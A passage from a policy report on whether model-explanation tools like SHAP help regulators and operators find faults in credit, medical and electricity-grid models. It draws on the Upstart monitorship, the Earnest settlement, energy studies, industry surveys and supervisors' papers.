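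The audit also did not settle the original complaint, because the monitor tested only a changed model. Before testing began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment so that colleges serving minority students had the same average as the rest.

### The search for a fairer model

The monitor looked for an alternative by training many versions of Upstart's core model on different subsets of its features and measuring the accuracy and approval gaps of each. It judged whole combinations of features by these results and did not rely on a list of the features most responsible for the gaps. In FinRegLab's earlier tests, automated searches also did better than dropping the features highest on such a list.

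Two versions stood out. The table compares them with the original model, and the financial estimates assume that the original model's predictions were correct.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Added prediction error, on Upstart's measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Models 2 and 4 both raised the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought the ratio for every group to at least 0.90. The monitor preferred Model 2 because its extra error fell within the uncertainty range for the original model's accuracy. That range was about 10 points, or about 5 by a narrower calculation. Model 2 was also just as good at predicting default.

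In a separate test, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor treated this result with caution, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose the features.

Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor did not recommend that it adopt Model 2. According to Relman Colfax's final report on the monitorship (2024), Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations on testing but rejected its standard for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough, arguing that it would make Upstart's model less accurate. The monitor replied that lenders will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it has to match the original's accuracy exactly.

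This dispute was about how much accuracy the law expects a lender to give up, so better explanations would not have resolved it. The monitor framed it under the disparate-impact rules that then applied to consumer credit. Those rules no longer apply, so lenders have less legal reason to look for such a model.

### Earnest and the inaccurate notices

Unlike in the Apple Card inquiry, where the bank's explanations supported its defence, the explanations that the student loan lender Earnest gave applicants formed part of the case against it in Massachusetts. Earnest had used automated underwriting since 2014 (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged, among other things, that applicants received inaccurate reasons for refusal and so could not understand their own creditworthiness (*AG Campbell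 Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's settlement document calls the notices "inaccurate and non-specific". The settlement took the place of litigation, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

The Office also objected to one of the model's features, the average rate at which a college's former students defaulted on their loans. It said that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and terms for one product. A feature ranking would have shown how heavily the model relied on the default rate, and an experienced reviewer might have questioned the feature after seeing its name. But showing that it harmed some groups more than others required comparing the groups' outcomes. According to the Office, Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact.

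A feature ranking could not have revealed two more of the alleged faults. Earnest had trained models on arbitrary decisions by its staff, and a ranking would show which features helped predict those decisions, but not whether they were sound. The care-management score had a similar problem because its developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Earnest also had a written rule that automatically refused applicants based on immigration status, which an investigator could find by reading the company's policies.

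Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, and report regularly on its compliance. An applicant who received one of the inaccurate notices could hardly have known that it was wrong. In both the Earnest and Apple Card cases, the reasons given to applicants became useful evidence because an authority could check them against the lender's records.

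### Which faults come to light

Public cases are a poor guide to how often each method works, because they include only faults that somebody found and disclosed. Developers can use SHAP to find a flaw, correct it before release and never mention it. Hall and colleagues described such a flaw in their credit-card model because they were writing about explanation methods. Lenders have little reason to disclose such flaws, so the public record probably understates how often explanations help developers.

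Upstart's own tests for early 2021 had also found a practically significant gap for Black applicants. Such findings can stay inside a company, but the public could read about this one in detail because Upstart had agreed to let the monitor publish its reports.

Access also affects which methods appear in the public cases. Outsiders can often obtain decisions and compare outcomes, but they seldom get the model, which most explanation tools need to query. Outcome comparisons would therefore probably dominate the public cases even if insiders found just as many faults with feature rankings. Some faults may go undetected whatever the method, especially where nobody has data on people's race or on whether they got the care they needed.

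Audits that find no violation are also less likely to become public, and the Apple Card report probably appeared because the complaints drew so much attention. Supervisors could get a fairer picture by asking firms to record every fault they find, how they found it, and which checks found nothing.

| Case | Fault or finding | What exposed or tested it | Access | Role of a feature-importance explanation |
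|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk | Asthma patients rated as low-risk because they had received intensive care | Reading a rule-based model, and later an additive one | Researchers with patient data and their own models | None used; a signed explanation for an asthma patient could have shown it, but a global ranking could easily have hidden it |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Reliance on text markers and other irrelevant cues | Testing on outside data, then heatmaps and generated images | Published methods and image data; no help from developers needed | Helped to identify the cues after the outside test |
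| Care-management score | Cost used as a stand-in for need | Comparing patients' health at equal scores | Hospital records of scores, race, spending and illness | Would have missed it, though heavy reliance on past spending might have raised suspicion |
| Apple Card | No unlawful discrimination found; poor explanations to customers | Regression on applicants' outcomes, and a review of the bank's reasons | Regulator with the bank's records and data | Reasons supported the bank but could not have cleared it alone |
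| Upstart | Lower approval rate for Black applicants | Outcome audit without credit controls | Monitor with data and software, by agreement | Ranking features by their link to race found no proxy and missed the gap |
| Earnest (alleged) | Harmful college default rate, immigration rule and inaccurate notices | State investigation | Attorney general, with the company's cooperation | Could have shown reliance on the default rate, but not its unequal effect; the inaccurate reasons were themselves a violation |

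## Studies of explanations in electricity systems

Electricity companies explain their models with the same tools that lenders and hospitals use, mostly SHAP, but none of the six documented cases comes from their sector. Researchers have mainly checked whether explanations of energy models make physical sense. Lenders have no comparable check, because no physical law determines how much a missed payment should raise the risk of default. Very few studies have involved the people who run or supervise the grid.

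### Models of the grid and models of households

Grid operators forecast demand, prices, wind and solar output, and grid stability. A bad forecast can lead an operator to hold too little power in reserve, which risks blackouts, or too much, which customers pay for. The operator's own engineers check these models first, and a regulator oversees the operator. In Texas, for example, the grid operator ERCOT answers to the state's Public Utility Commission and legislature. According to *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), a control-room operator wants to know why tomorrow's forecast is low before committing reserves, whereas a regulator wants assurance that the model behaves sensibly.

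Utilities also use models to flag suspected electricity theft, set payment terms or choose which customers to offer support. Mistakes here harm particular households, which may face an inspection, an accusation or a deposit they can't afford, or miss out on help. Consumer regulators, data protection authorities and equality bodies would be the natural overseers. Protected traits matter mainly in these models, since forecasts of national demand aren't used to make decisions about individuals. The EU's AI Act leaves most grid forecasting outside its high-risk class, and Ofgem's guidance for Britain is only good practice, so overseers can't enforce much under either.

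Errors in models that detect electricity theft can stay hidden much longer than errors in grid forecasts. A grid operator usually learns within a day how wrong a forecast was, but a utility learns whether a household was stealing only if it sends an inspector. A lender has a similar problem, since it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### What moves the frequency of the grid

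European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when power stations generate more than customers use and falls when they generate less, and a large deviation can cause a blackout. Some deviations arise because companies trade electricity mostly in one-hour blocks. Suppose demand falls steadily from 62 to 58 gigawatts during an hour while power stations produce a constant 60. The grid is 2 gigawatts short at the start and has a surplus of 2 at the end. If output then drops to 56 for the next block, the grid is suddenly 2 short again and the frequency falls sharply.

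Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021), in *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*, looked for the causes of such deviations in continental Europe, the Nordic countries and Great Britain. They collected hourly data for 2015 to 2019 with 66 features, including demand, prices, the output of each type of power station and the errors in earlier forecasts. Many features were "ramps", the change in a quantity from one hour to the next. The researchers trained boosted trees to predict four measures for each hour, including the largest deviation from 50 Hz, the steepest change in frequency around the start of the hour, and the average squared deviation, which indicates how hard the control systems have to work. They then ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values.

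| Grid | Most important for the largest deviation | Most important for control effort |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | Ramp in demand | Ramp in demand |
| Nordic | Errors in forecasting the ramps in generation and demand | The same forecast errors |
| Great Britain | Many features of similar weight, with wind output and ramps and errors in forecasting solar ramps slightly ahead | Day-ahead price and wind output |

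The Nordic result suggests better forecasts as a remedy, which Kruse and colleagues propose. But forecast error can't serve as a warning, because nobody knows it until afterwards. The British price result is easier to misread. A price agreed the day before does not itself change the frequency. Like control effort, it is high by day and low at night, and it probably stands in for other conditions at busy times.

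Kruse and colleagues' models explained up to 14.7 times as much of the variation as the average daily pattern did. That figure, from Britain, is less impressive than it sounds, because no model can explain more than 100% of the variation, so the daily pattern must have explained less than 7%. The test hours were also picked at random from the same five years as the training data. Many of them were therefore next to hours the model had trained on, which made the test easier than one on a later year would have been.

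### Checking the explanation against physics

To check the rankings, Kruse and colleagues estimated how fast each type of power station changes its output relative to the fastest type in the same grid:

$$s_k\approx\frac{\Delta X_k}{\Delta X_m}\cdot\frac{r_k}{r_m}.$$

Here $\Delta X_k$ is the typical hourly change in output from type $k$, $r_k$ is the rate at which such plants can adjust, and $m$ is the fastest type. If fast plants cause the jumps at the start of the hour, an increase in their output should push the frequency up, and an increase from slow plants should go with a lower frequency. The SHAP values fitted this pattern, even for hard coal, which counted as slow in Britain but as fast in continental Europe, where nuclear and lignite plants are slower.

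Checking SHAP against physics was most useful where features were correlated, as demand, prices and the output of different plants are, because correlation can make any ranking misleading. In continental Europe, increases in nuclear output went with upward jumps in frequency, so a simple correlation would have listed nuclear power among the causes. SHAP gave it the opposite sign, as expected for the slowest plants on the grid. But the version of SHAP that Kruse and colleagues used separates features by mixing values from different hours, so it can test the model on impossible combinations that were never in its training data, such as midday sunshine at midnight. Agreement with physics gives some reassurance that these combinations did not distort the result.

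Britain's gas plants were the one exception, because they are fast but had the sign of slow plants. Kruse and colleagues explain that gas supplies most of Britain's balancing reserve, so gas plants respond to frequency jumps instead of causing them. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, just as they had introduced ramping speeds to explain differences they had already seen in the SHAP results.

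Loose physical reasoning can fit almost any finding. The text of the preprint says that a drop in gas output *dampens* the effect of a drop in solar power in continental Europe, and gives the reason that gas plants are fast and often balance the grid. The figure caption says that a drop in gas output *amplifies* the effect. One could defend that too, since a grid that loses gas and solar power together is shorter of electricity. Kruse and colleagues warn that SHAP values "alone do not give scientific insights" and that experts have to test the causes the values suggest.

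### A numerical check on wind turbines

Wind turbines allow a stricter test, because engineers can calculate roughly what the explanation should be. The power a turbine produces is

$$P=\tfrac12\,\rho A v^3 c_p,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ the area the blades sweep, $v$ the wind speed and $c_p$ the share of the wind's power that the turbine captures. Below the turbine's maximum output, air that is 5% denser should give about 5% more power at the same wind speed. If an explanation shows denser air lowering the prediction, the model has probably learned something false.

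In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) scored machine-learning models by how closely their Shapley values agreed with those of a simple physical model. The data came from four turbines at one site over two years. They trained many models on between two weeks and three months of data and tested them on a full year, which included weather absent from the training data.

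The usual accuracy check, a model's error on held-back data from its own training period, was only weakly correlated with its error over the year (0.26). Models whose explanations agreed more closely with physics tended to make smaller errors over the year (a correlation of −0.63). This is some of the best evidence that explanations can help an overseer choose a model that will stay accurate when conditions change.

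Agreement with physics is useful for rejecting bad models but not for picking the best one. The physical model had the largest average error, 43.8 kilowatts, compared with 33.6 for a large neural network trained on a full year of data. That type of network was the most accurate and agreed least with physics. On one turbine, adjusting the training to make the network agree more closely with physics raised the error by less than 2% for some versions.

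In another experiment, Letzgus and Müller used explanations to look for faults in a turbine, adding an artificial misalignment with the wind so that they knew the true loss of power. In one February reading, the turbine produced about 40 kilowatts more than expected at that wind speed, so checking its output would not have revealed a problem. The explanation showed that the turbine was badly misaligned and that favourable weather had hidden the loss. SHAP got the size of the loss right only when they compared each reading with a correctly aligned turbine at the same wind speed. The usual baseline, the average of the training data, gave the wrong amounts. Letzgus and Müller also point out that an operator could monitor the alignment directly.

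### Finding electricity theft in Spain

Utilities already use models to decide which households to inspect for electricity theft. *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (2020) reports one at State Grid of China, and *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) describes another at a Spanish utility. NTL stands for non-technical losses, the industry's term for theft and other unbilled electricity.

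Their example covers a region with more than a million customers. They trained and tested a boosted-tree model on about 10,500 recorded cases of loss and almost 300,000 inspections that found none. The model predicts how much electricity the company would recover by visiting a household. Its features include past visits, threats to technicians, disconnection for non-payment, and the number of frauds found in the customer's building, street and zone. The system also uses local incomes, on the premise that people in poorer areas may steal more.

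SHAP revealed a fault in the model: for one customer, the time since an earlier failed inspection raised the prediction by about 25,000 kilowatt-hours, ten times as much as for anyone else. Coma-Puig and Carmona traced this to a single theft of 260,000 kilowatt-hours in the training data. The next largest theft was around 50,000, and a typical customer uses 3,500 a year. They reduced the recorded size of the 260,000 kilowatt-hour theft to about a quarter and dropped two features that appeared unimportant or redundant in the SHAP results. Among the 200 customers ranked highest in the test data, the recoverable electricity rose from 249,243 to 257,039 kilowatt-hours.

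The 3% gain on one test set could be luck, and the company could have found the outlier by sorting its recorded thefts by size. Still, SHAP showed which predictions the outlier had distorted, and the company's specialists could use the method without understanding boosted trees.

Coma-Puig and Carmona say the process makes the model fairer, but they measure recovered electricity and ranking quality, and do not compare fruitless inspections between rich and poor areas. Fruitless inspections are common. Even many of the system's good campaigns, which targeted customers with cancelled contracts, found losses on only about half of the visits. Coma-Puig and Carmona also acknowledge that the company inspects some kinds of customers far more than others, which distorts the records. In an invented example of how that could mislead both the model and its explanation, two zones have the same number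 of households and the same rate of theft.

| | Zone A | Zone B |
|---|---|---|
| Households that steal | 5% | 5% |
| Inspections last year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Thefts found | 50 | 5 |
| Thefts found per inspection | 5% | 5% |

A model that counts past frauds by zone will give Zone A higher scores. The company will then inspect Zone A even more, and next year's count will seem to confirm the pattern. SHAP would correctly list "fraud in the zone" as a reason for suspecting a household in Zone A, and the reason sounds sensible, but the last row of the table shows that the suspicion is unfounded. An auditor would need the number of inspections as well as thefts, and ideally some inspections of randomly chosen homes, because inspectors do not choose homes at random.

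The company may keep a bias even after an explanation reveals it. In a footnote, Coma-Puig and Carmona say that a company might keep a pattern that raises predictions for one region if it wants to visit those customers more. An outside regulator might object, but the process they describe doesn't include one.

### What the research literature measures

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques for energy and power systems* (Machlev, Heistrene and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the early work. It argued that engineers who must account for their decisions find it hard to trust or justify a black box's recommendations, and it presented explanations as a promising remedy. Later papers often state this benefit as if it had already been shown. For example, the introduction to *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (2026), a wind-power study, says that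 its approach "empowers grid operators and policymakers to make more informed decisions".

A more recent review, *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (Arabzadeh and Frank, 2025), gives reasons for doubt. It examined 50 studies of demand, price and renewable forecasts, 62% of which used post-hoc methods, especially SHAP. Only 23% reported how much computing the explanations took, which matters in a control room that needs a new forecast every few minutes. Fewer than 15% gave evidence that the explanations were robust, for example that they stayed stable when the data changed slightly. Many showed a standard importance chart without saying who would use it or for what decision.

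Under the review's scoring rules, a study could get full marks for relevance to users by naming a user, such as a grid operator, and linking the explanation to a task, such as designing tariffs. It did not have to show that anyone performed the task better with the explanation. One of the review's main examples of robustness testing came from a study of retail sales, not electricity.

One tool in the review does address a practical decision. Heistrene and colleagues compare the SHAP explanation of each electricity-price forecast with the model's usual behaviour and use the result to compute a trust score. Arabzadeh and Frank report that the score was very good at identifying unreliable forecasts when market conditions changed. A trader could act on a low score without interpreting a chart, and the tool's designers can test the score by counting the bad forecasts it identifies.

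### Trials with operators

At the Dutch grid operator TenneT, all eight senior operators who use an AI tool called GridOptions took part in a trial in their own control room. The tool suggests ways to prevent overloaded power lines over the next 24 hours. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion Management* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 90 out of 100 for completing tasks with the tool and 69 for trust. Three of the operators also rated its usability, giving it an average of 92, but the researchers had chosen two of those three because they had used the tool so well.

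GridOptions shows operators several plans and their effects on the grid, rather than ranking features. Operators can inspect which lines each plan would leave overloaded. This gives them something to check, which helped people in the credit and X-ray experiments. However, the trial measured whether operators could navigate the tool, and Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that it included no poor suggestions from the AI. It therefore can't show whether operators would notice a bad plan.

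Dix, Koltermann and colleagues studied feature importance at Boxberg, a large German coal-fired power station. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, they describe a screen that flags unusual readings and explains them in five ways. In September 2023 they interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each. All five gave their highest rating to a chart of the sensors that contributed most to the alarm, because they could use it to decide where to send a colleague to look. An operator who follows the chart to a coal mill soon finds out whether anything is wrong there, but a loan officer who reads "recent missed payment" has no similar way to check the model. The researchers collected opinions about a demonstration that ran on old data, and did not count how many faults operators found or missed.

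In *Evaluating explainability of time series models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues asked 14 control-room operators at two industrial sites for their opinions and also tested whether the operators could predict what the model would do. A person can pass that test and still accept a wrong prediction, as the participants in the Financial Conduct Authority's trial did when they understood a lender's rule but failed to question it.

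### Whether explanations have helped anyone oversee the grid

No published case appears to show a feature-importance explanation leading an energy regulator, a grid operator or a market monitor to a better decision. Companies may have private examples, but the public claims rest on expected benefits. ERCOT already uses machine learning to forecast the charge in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), a presentation by two ERCOT staff, calls explanations essential for trust and compliance. It lists better forecasts and a more reliable grid among the possible benefits but measures neither.

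The work closest to a regulator's own question is an academic study, *Regulatory Changes in Power Systems Explored with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Pütz, Kruse and colleagues trained models on data from before and after two changes to German market rules, one of which split the joint German-Austrian trading zone, and used SHAP to see how the models differed. A regulator could use the same method to review a new rule, but fuel prices, weather and the mix of power stations also change over time, so the rule would not necessarily be the cause of a difference between the models.

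A market monitor, by contrast, has to spot companies that manipulate prices. *Understanding electricity prices beyond the merit order principle using explainable AI* (2022) used SHAP to explain German prices by features such as demand, wind, solar power and fuel costs. Wind seemed to affect prices more than solar did. This could help a monitor judge what price is normal, but such features would not show that a company had withheld power to raise prices. The monitor would see at most a price that the model failed to predict, and would then need the company's bids and outage records.

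Grid operators could test the value of explanations more easily than hospitals or banks can, because they keep years of forecasts and know how each one turned out. They could show explanations to half their staff, as a bank could with its loan officers, and have everyone work through replays of ordinary days and of days on which a sensor failed or a forecast went badly wrong.

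## Surveys and supervisors' papers on how explanations are used

Financial regulators, unlike energy regulators, have asked companies how often they explain their models. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 financial firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of the firms used AI, and 81% of those users applied some explanation method. The most common were feature importance (a general ranking of features), at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. More than half of the firms used at least three methods.

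Most of these tools suit the models the firms were running. Gradient boosting, the technique behind boosted trees, accounted for 32% of the AI uses they reported. Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, came next with 10%.

### Many firms explain models they only partly understand

In the same survey, 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. If every firm answered both questions, about 72 firms used an explanation method and about 34 claimed complete understanding. Even if all 34 were among the 72, at least 38 firms, more than half of those with an explanation method, did not claim to understand their AI completely.

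The Bank of England attributes firms' partial understanding largely to models they buy from other companies. A bank can run SHAP on a purchased fraud detector if the vendor lets it submit enough altered records. But the bank can't learn from the resulting feature ranking what data the vendor trained the model on, or how well the model works for customers unlike those in that data.

Purchased AI has become more common in important systems since 2024. That year, it made up a third of all uses, and firms rated 16% of purchased uses and 16% of in-house uses as highly material, so about a third of the highly material uses were purchased. The Bank and the FCA published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Purchased AI now accounts for 53% of highly material systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality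 systems at UK financial firms*). The two surveys may not count systems in the same way, but the increase is large. Overall adoption has also risen, to 86% (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). The figures for SHAP and feature importance describe 2024, when a smaller share of the most important systems was purchased.

The 81% is the share of firms, rather than models, that use explanations. A typical large UK bank in the survey had 39 uses of AI, and it would count as using explanations if it ran SHAP on just one of them. Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low materiality, so some of the explanations probably concern systems that nobody outside the firm worries about. A firm that computes a ranking and never looks at it again also gives the same answer as one whose validators reject models because of what they find.

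The survey also gives some reason to doubt that explanations have displaced other checks. Among firms using AI, 88% monitored accuracy or similar measures, and 72% monitored robustness and stability. About 74% of respondents had practices for data ethics, bias and fairness, though only 34% had practices designed for AI. These figures don't show how many lenders compared refusals across groups, the check that exposed the gap at Upstart.

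### Who uses explanations inside a company

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. They found that most explanations in use served machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, and that few reached the people the models affected.

The interviews predate most of the current rules and did not use a random sample. If the pattern still holds, much of the 81% reflects engineers looking for faults in their own models, the cooperative setting in which Bordt and colleagues expect explanations to work best. Customers can benefit without seeing a SHAP chart if an engineer uses one to catch a fault before release. But the fact that an explanation helps an engineer debug a model doesn't show that a regulator could rely on it to judge the company.

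Firms that use several methods also have to decide what to do when the results conflict. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists to find out what they counted as disagreement, then turned the answers into measures and applied them to six explanation methods. The simplest measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

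$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k},$$

where $T_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features in explanation $A$. Stricter measures also require the features to have the same sign or the same rank. Here is an invented example for one refused applicant, in which a plus means that the feature raised the predicted risk.

| Rank | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payment (+) | High card use (+) |
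| 2 | High card use (+) | Missed payment (−) |
| 3 | Low income (+) | Number of loans (+) |

The two lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only card use has the same sign in both, so agreement falls to 1/3 if signs must also match. It falls to zero if ranks must match, because no feature has the same rank in both. A validator who reported only the first figure would make the methods look much more consistent than they are.

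Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagreed. They then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The practitioners mostly used rules of thumb. Some preferred SHAP because of its theory or because it was newer than LIME, and others picked whichever explanation better matched their intuition.

Choosing an explanation by intuition is a poor way to find a model's faults. If the model has learned something absurd, an accurate explanation will look absurd, and the practitioner may discard it for one that looks sensible. The practitioner doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but the regulator sees the same result as if the firm had chosen the flattering explanation on purpose. More than half of the firms in the UK survey had at least three methods to choose from. A firm could avoid the problem by recording, before it runs the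 tools, which method it will report and what it will do if another method gives a different explanation.

### What makers of medical AI disclose

The public record on medical devices often lacks information more basic than a feature ranking. The FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored about 1,000 of these summaries on 17 items, including the training data and the model's performance. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance.

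*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by John Lin and colleagues, reviewed 691 devices cleared up to 2023. About 95% of the devices' public summaries gave no demographic information about the patients studied. Manufacturers may have told the FDA much more in confidence, so these omissions don't show that the devices went untested.

A hospital that relies on the public summary usually can't tell whether a device works as well for older or Black patients as for others. Adding SHAP values to the summary would not help. The manufacturer would have to publish error rates by group, which it can do as easily for a black box as for a scorecard.

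### Explanation tools as a condition of use

Insurance supervisors have come closest to making a feature-importance tool a condition of using an opaque model. In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper on how its existing principles apply to AI. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) summarise the paper's guidance on explanation in *Managing explanations*. They wrote for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, but the views are their own.

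The IAIS reportedly wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations of AI outcomes, especially where a system materially affects consumers or an insurer's solvency. Insurers could meet this requirement by using only simple systems, or by using complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional models. They could also deploy a complex system on the condition that they use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, "with recognition of the limitations of such techniques".

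The IAIS says insurers could consider a simpler model if the risks are high or explanation tools have limitations. If a highly complex system can't reach the desired level of explainability, it says insurers should add and document other measures, such as guardrails and human oversight. An insurer with a profitable opaque model will prefer to add these measures, so a supervisor who wants a simpler model would have to insist on one.

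Naming LIME and Shapley values together is also risky because LIME did far worse than the best SHAP tools in FinRegLab's tests on complex credit models. Insurance models may have fewer features, which would make them easier to explain with LIME, but insurers don't have to check this if using any named tool satisfies the condition. The supervisor could instead set a test, for example that customers who match on the reported features usually get similar premiums.

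Even a well-computed explanation can become misleading when it is presented to a customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an IAIS example in which an insurer tells a driver that the premium depended 40% on driving history, 30% on the type of vehicle and 20% on location. SHAP doesn't produce such percentages. If the average premium is £600 and this driver pays £700, SHAP divides the £100 difference among the factors in amounts that can be positive or negative, and the insurer has to convert these into percentages.

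| Feature | SHAP share | Share of total size, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Driving history | +£80 | 44% |
| Vehicle type | +£60 | 33% |
| Location | −£40 | 22% |

The driver would reasonably take location as one reason for the high premium, although it lowered the premium by £40. Someone who moved house because of this explanation could end up paying more.

### Allowing a model that nobody can fully explain

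Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five faults in explanation methods. Explanations can misrepresent the model, change sharply after small changes in the data, fail to hold for a wider population, and look plausible while being misleading. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They still think a supervisor could require firms to use several methods at once for black-box models in critical activities, because different readers need different explanations.

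They also suggest that supervisors could sometimes waive part of the requirement. A firm could use a complex model that falls short of the supervisor's explainability standards if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and the supervisor would take account of how risky the use was. In return, the firm would accept safeguards:

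- frequent tests that the model gives stable and repeatable results, some of them by outsiders
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions
- for uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, readiness to stop using the model quickly once a flaw appears.

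The requirement to beat a simpler model is useful because the firm has to build one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers compare the complex model with challengers under widely different conditions. In Baesens and colleagues' comparison, for example, a lender would have had a good case for boosted trees where 15% of borrowers defaulted, but none where only 0.25% did.

The requirement that the gap be *limited* is much harder to apply. According to the paper, there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is complete, so neither the firm nor the supervisor can measure the gap. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that explainability is a matter of degree and that a supervisor may conclude "yes, to a certain extent". A firm and a sceptical examiner could therefore look at the same SHAP chart and disagree about whether the gap is small.

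It is also uncertain how far a waiver would extend to lending. The FSI paper rates credit and insurance underwriting as high in both model complexity and the need for explainability, according to a table in Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*. Summarising documents is also complex but needs little explanation. Supervisors should therefore be slowest to grant waivers for underwriting, where lenders and insurers have the most to gain from them. In the United States, a lender with a supervisor's waiver would still have to give refused applicants specific reasons.

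Human oversight is the least convincing of the safeguards. People who saw explanations in the credit and medical experiments often missed the model's mistakes, and supervisors have begun to express doubts too. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put more weight on overall accountability than on having a person involved in each decision. An accountable executive still needs evidence of how the model performs, but can get it from tests on thousands of cases instead of reviewing them one at a time.

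The other safeguards are better suited to catching models that malfunction than models that discriminate. A model can refuse too many Black applicants while its outputs look the same every month, so no circuit breaker would trip. Monitoring would reveal the problem only if someone broke the results down by group. The FSI paper does not include that step in its safeguards, so a lender could follow all of them and still miss the problem.

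### A limit on the damage

The FSI paper proposes a safeguard for models that set a bank's capital, and this safeguard doesn't require explaining the model. Some banks already use machine learning to set capital. Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used it to calculate capital for credit risk. Supervisors worry that such a model will underestimate the risk and leave the bank with too little capital to absorb losses.

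The international Basel III rules already limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose the standard rules value a bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, at £10 billion, and the bank's own models value them at £6 billion. The Basel floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank has to use £7.25 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allowing them only for certain types of exposure. A floor of 85%, for instance, would raise the figure to £8.5 billion. This would limit the damage a badly flawed model could do to the bank's capital, even if nobody understood the flaw.

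Borrowers have no equivalent protection, because a refusal is all or nothing. A lender could do something similar by sending refused applicants near the cut-off to a simpler model, or by approving a small random sample of them to see who repays. Some of the sampled applicants would default, at a cost to the lender. The FSI paper doesn't discuss either idea.

Requiring explanations to make sense can also have drawbacks. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements need results that are "plausible and intuitive", and the FSI paper cites Dutch supervisors' warning that AI may fail this test while producing better estimates. A bank could then give up the better model, or adjust the explanation until it looked intuitive, as He and colleagues did with their insulin tool. Letzgus and Müller found a similar conflict in wind power, where the most accurate network agreed least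 with physics.

Supervisors also differ on models that firms buy from vendors. Under the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates' standards, a bank must not treat a purchased model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Japan's financial regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. Many UK firms would find the Emirati rule hard to meet because they only partly understand their AI. The Japanese approach would let them keep using purchased models, but a vendor that discloses little may then face less scrutiny than a bank that built the same model itself.

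### German doubts about explanations as evidence

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is more sceptical. In the summary of its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), it accepts that explanation methods help researchers make discoveries and industry improve models, but calls their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures and digital consumer protection "questionable". The white paper is addressed to experts working on implementing the EU's AI Act, some of whom might otherwise write SHAP into a standard.

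The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, considers what happens when the person supplying an explanation wants to deceive its reader. Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), an industry association's account of the agency's white paper, names two of the problems: different explanation methods give conflicting results, and people can manipulate those results.

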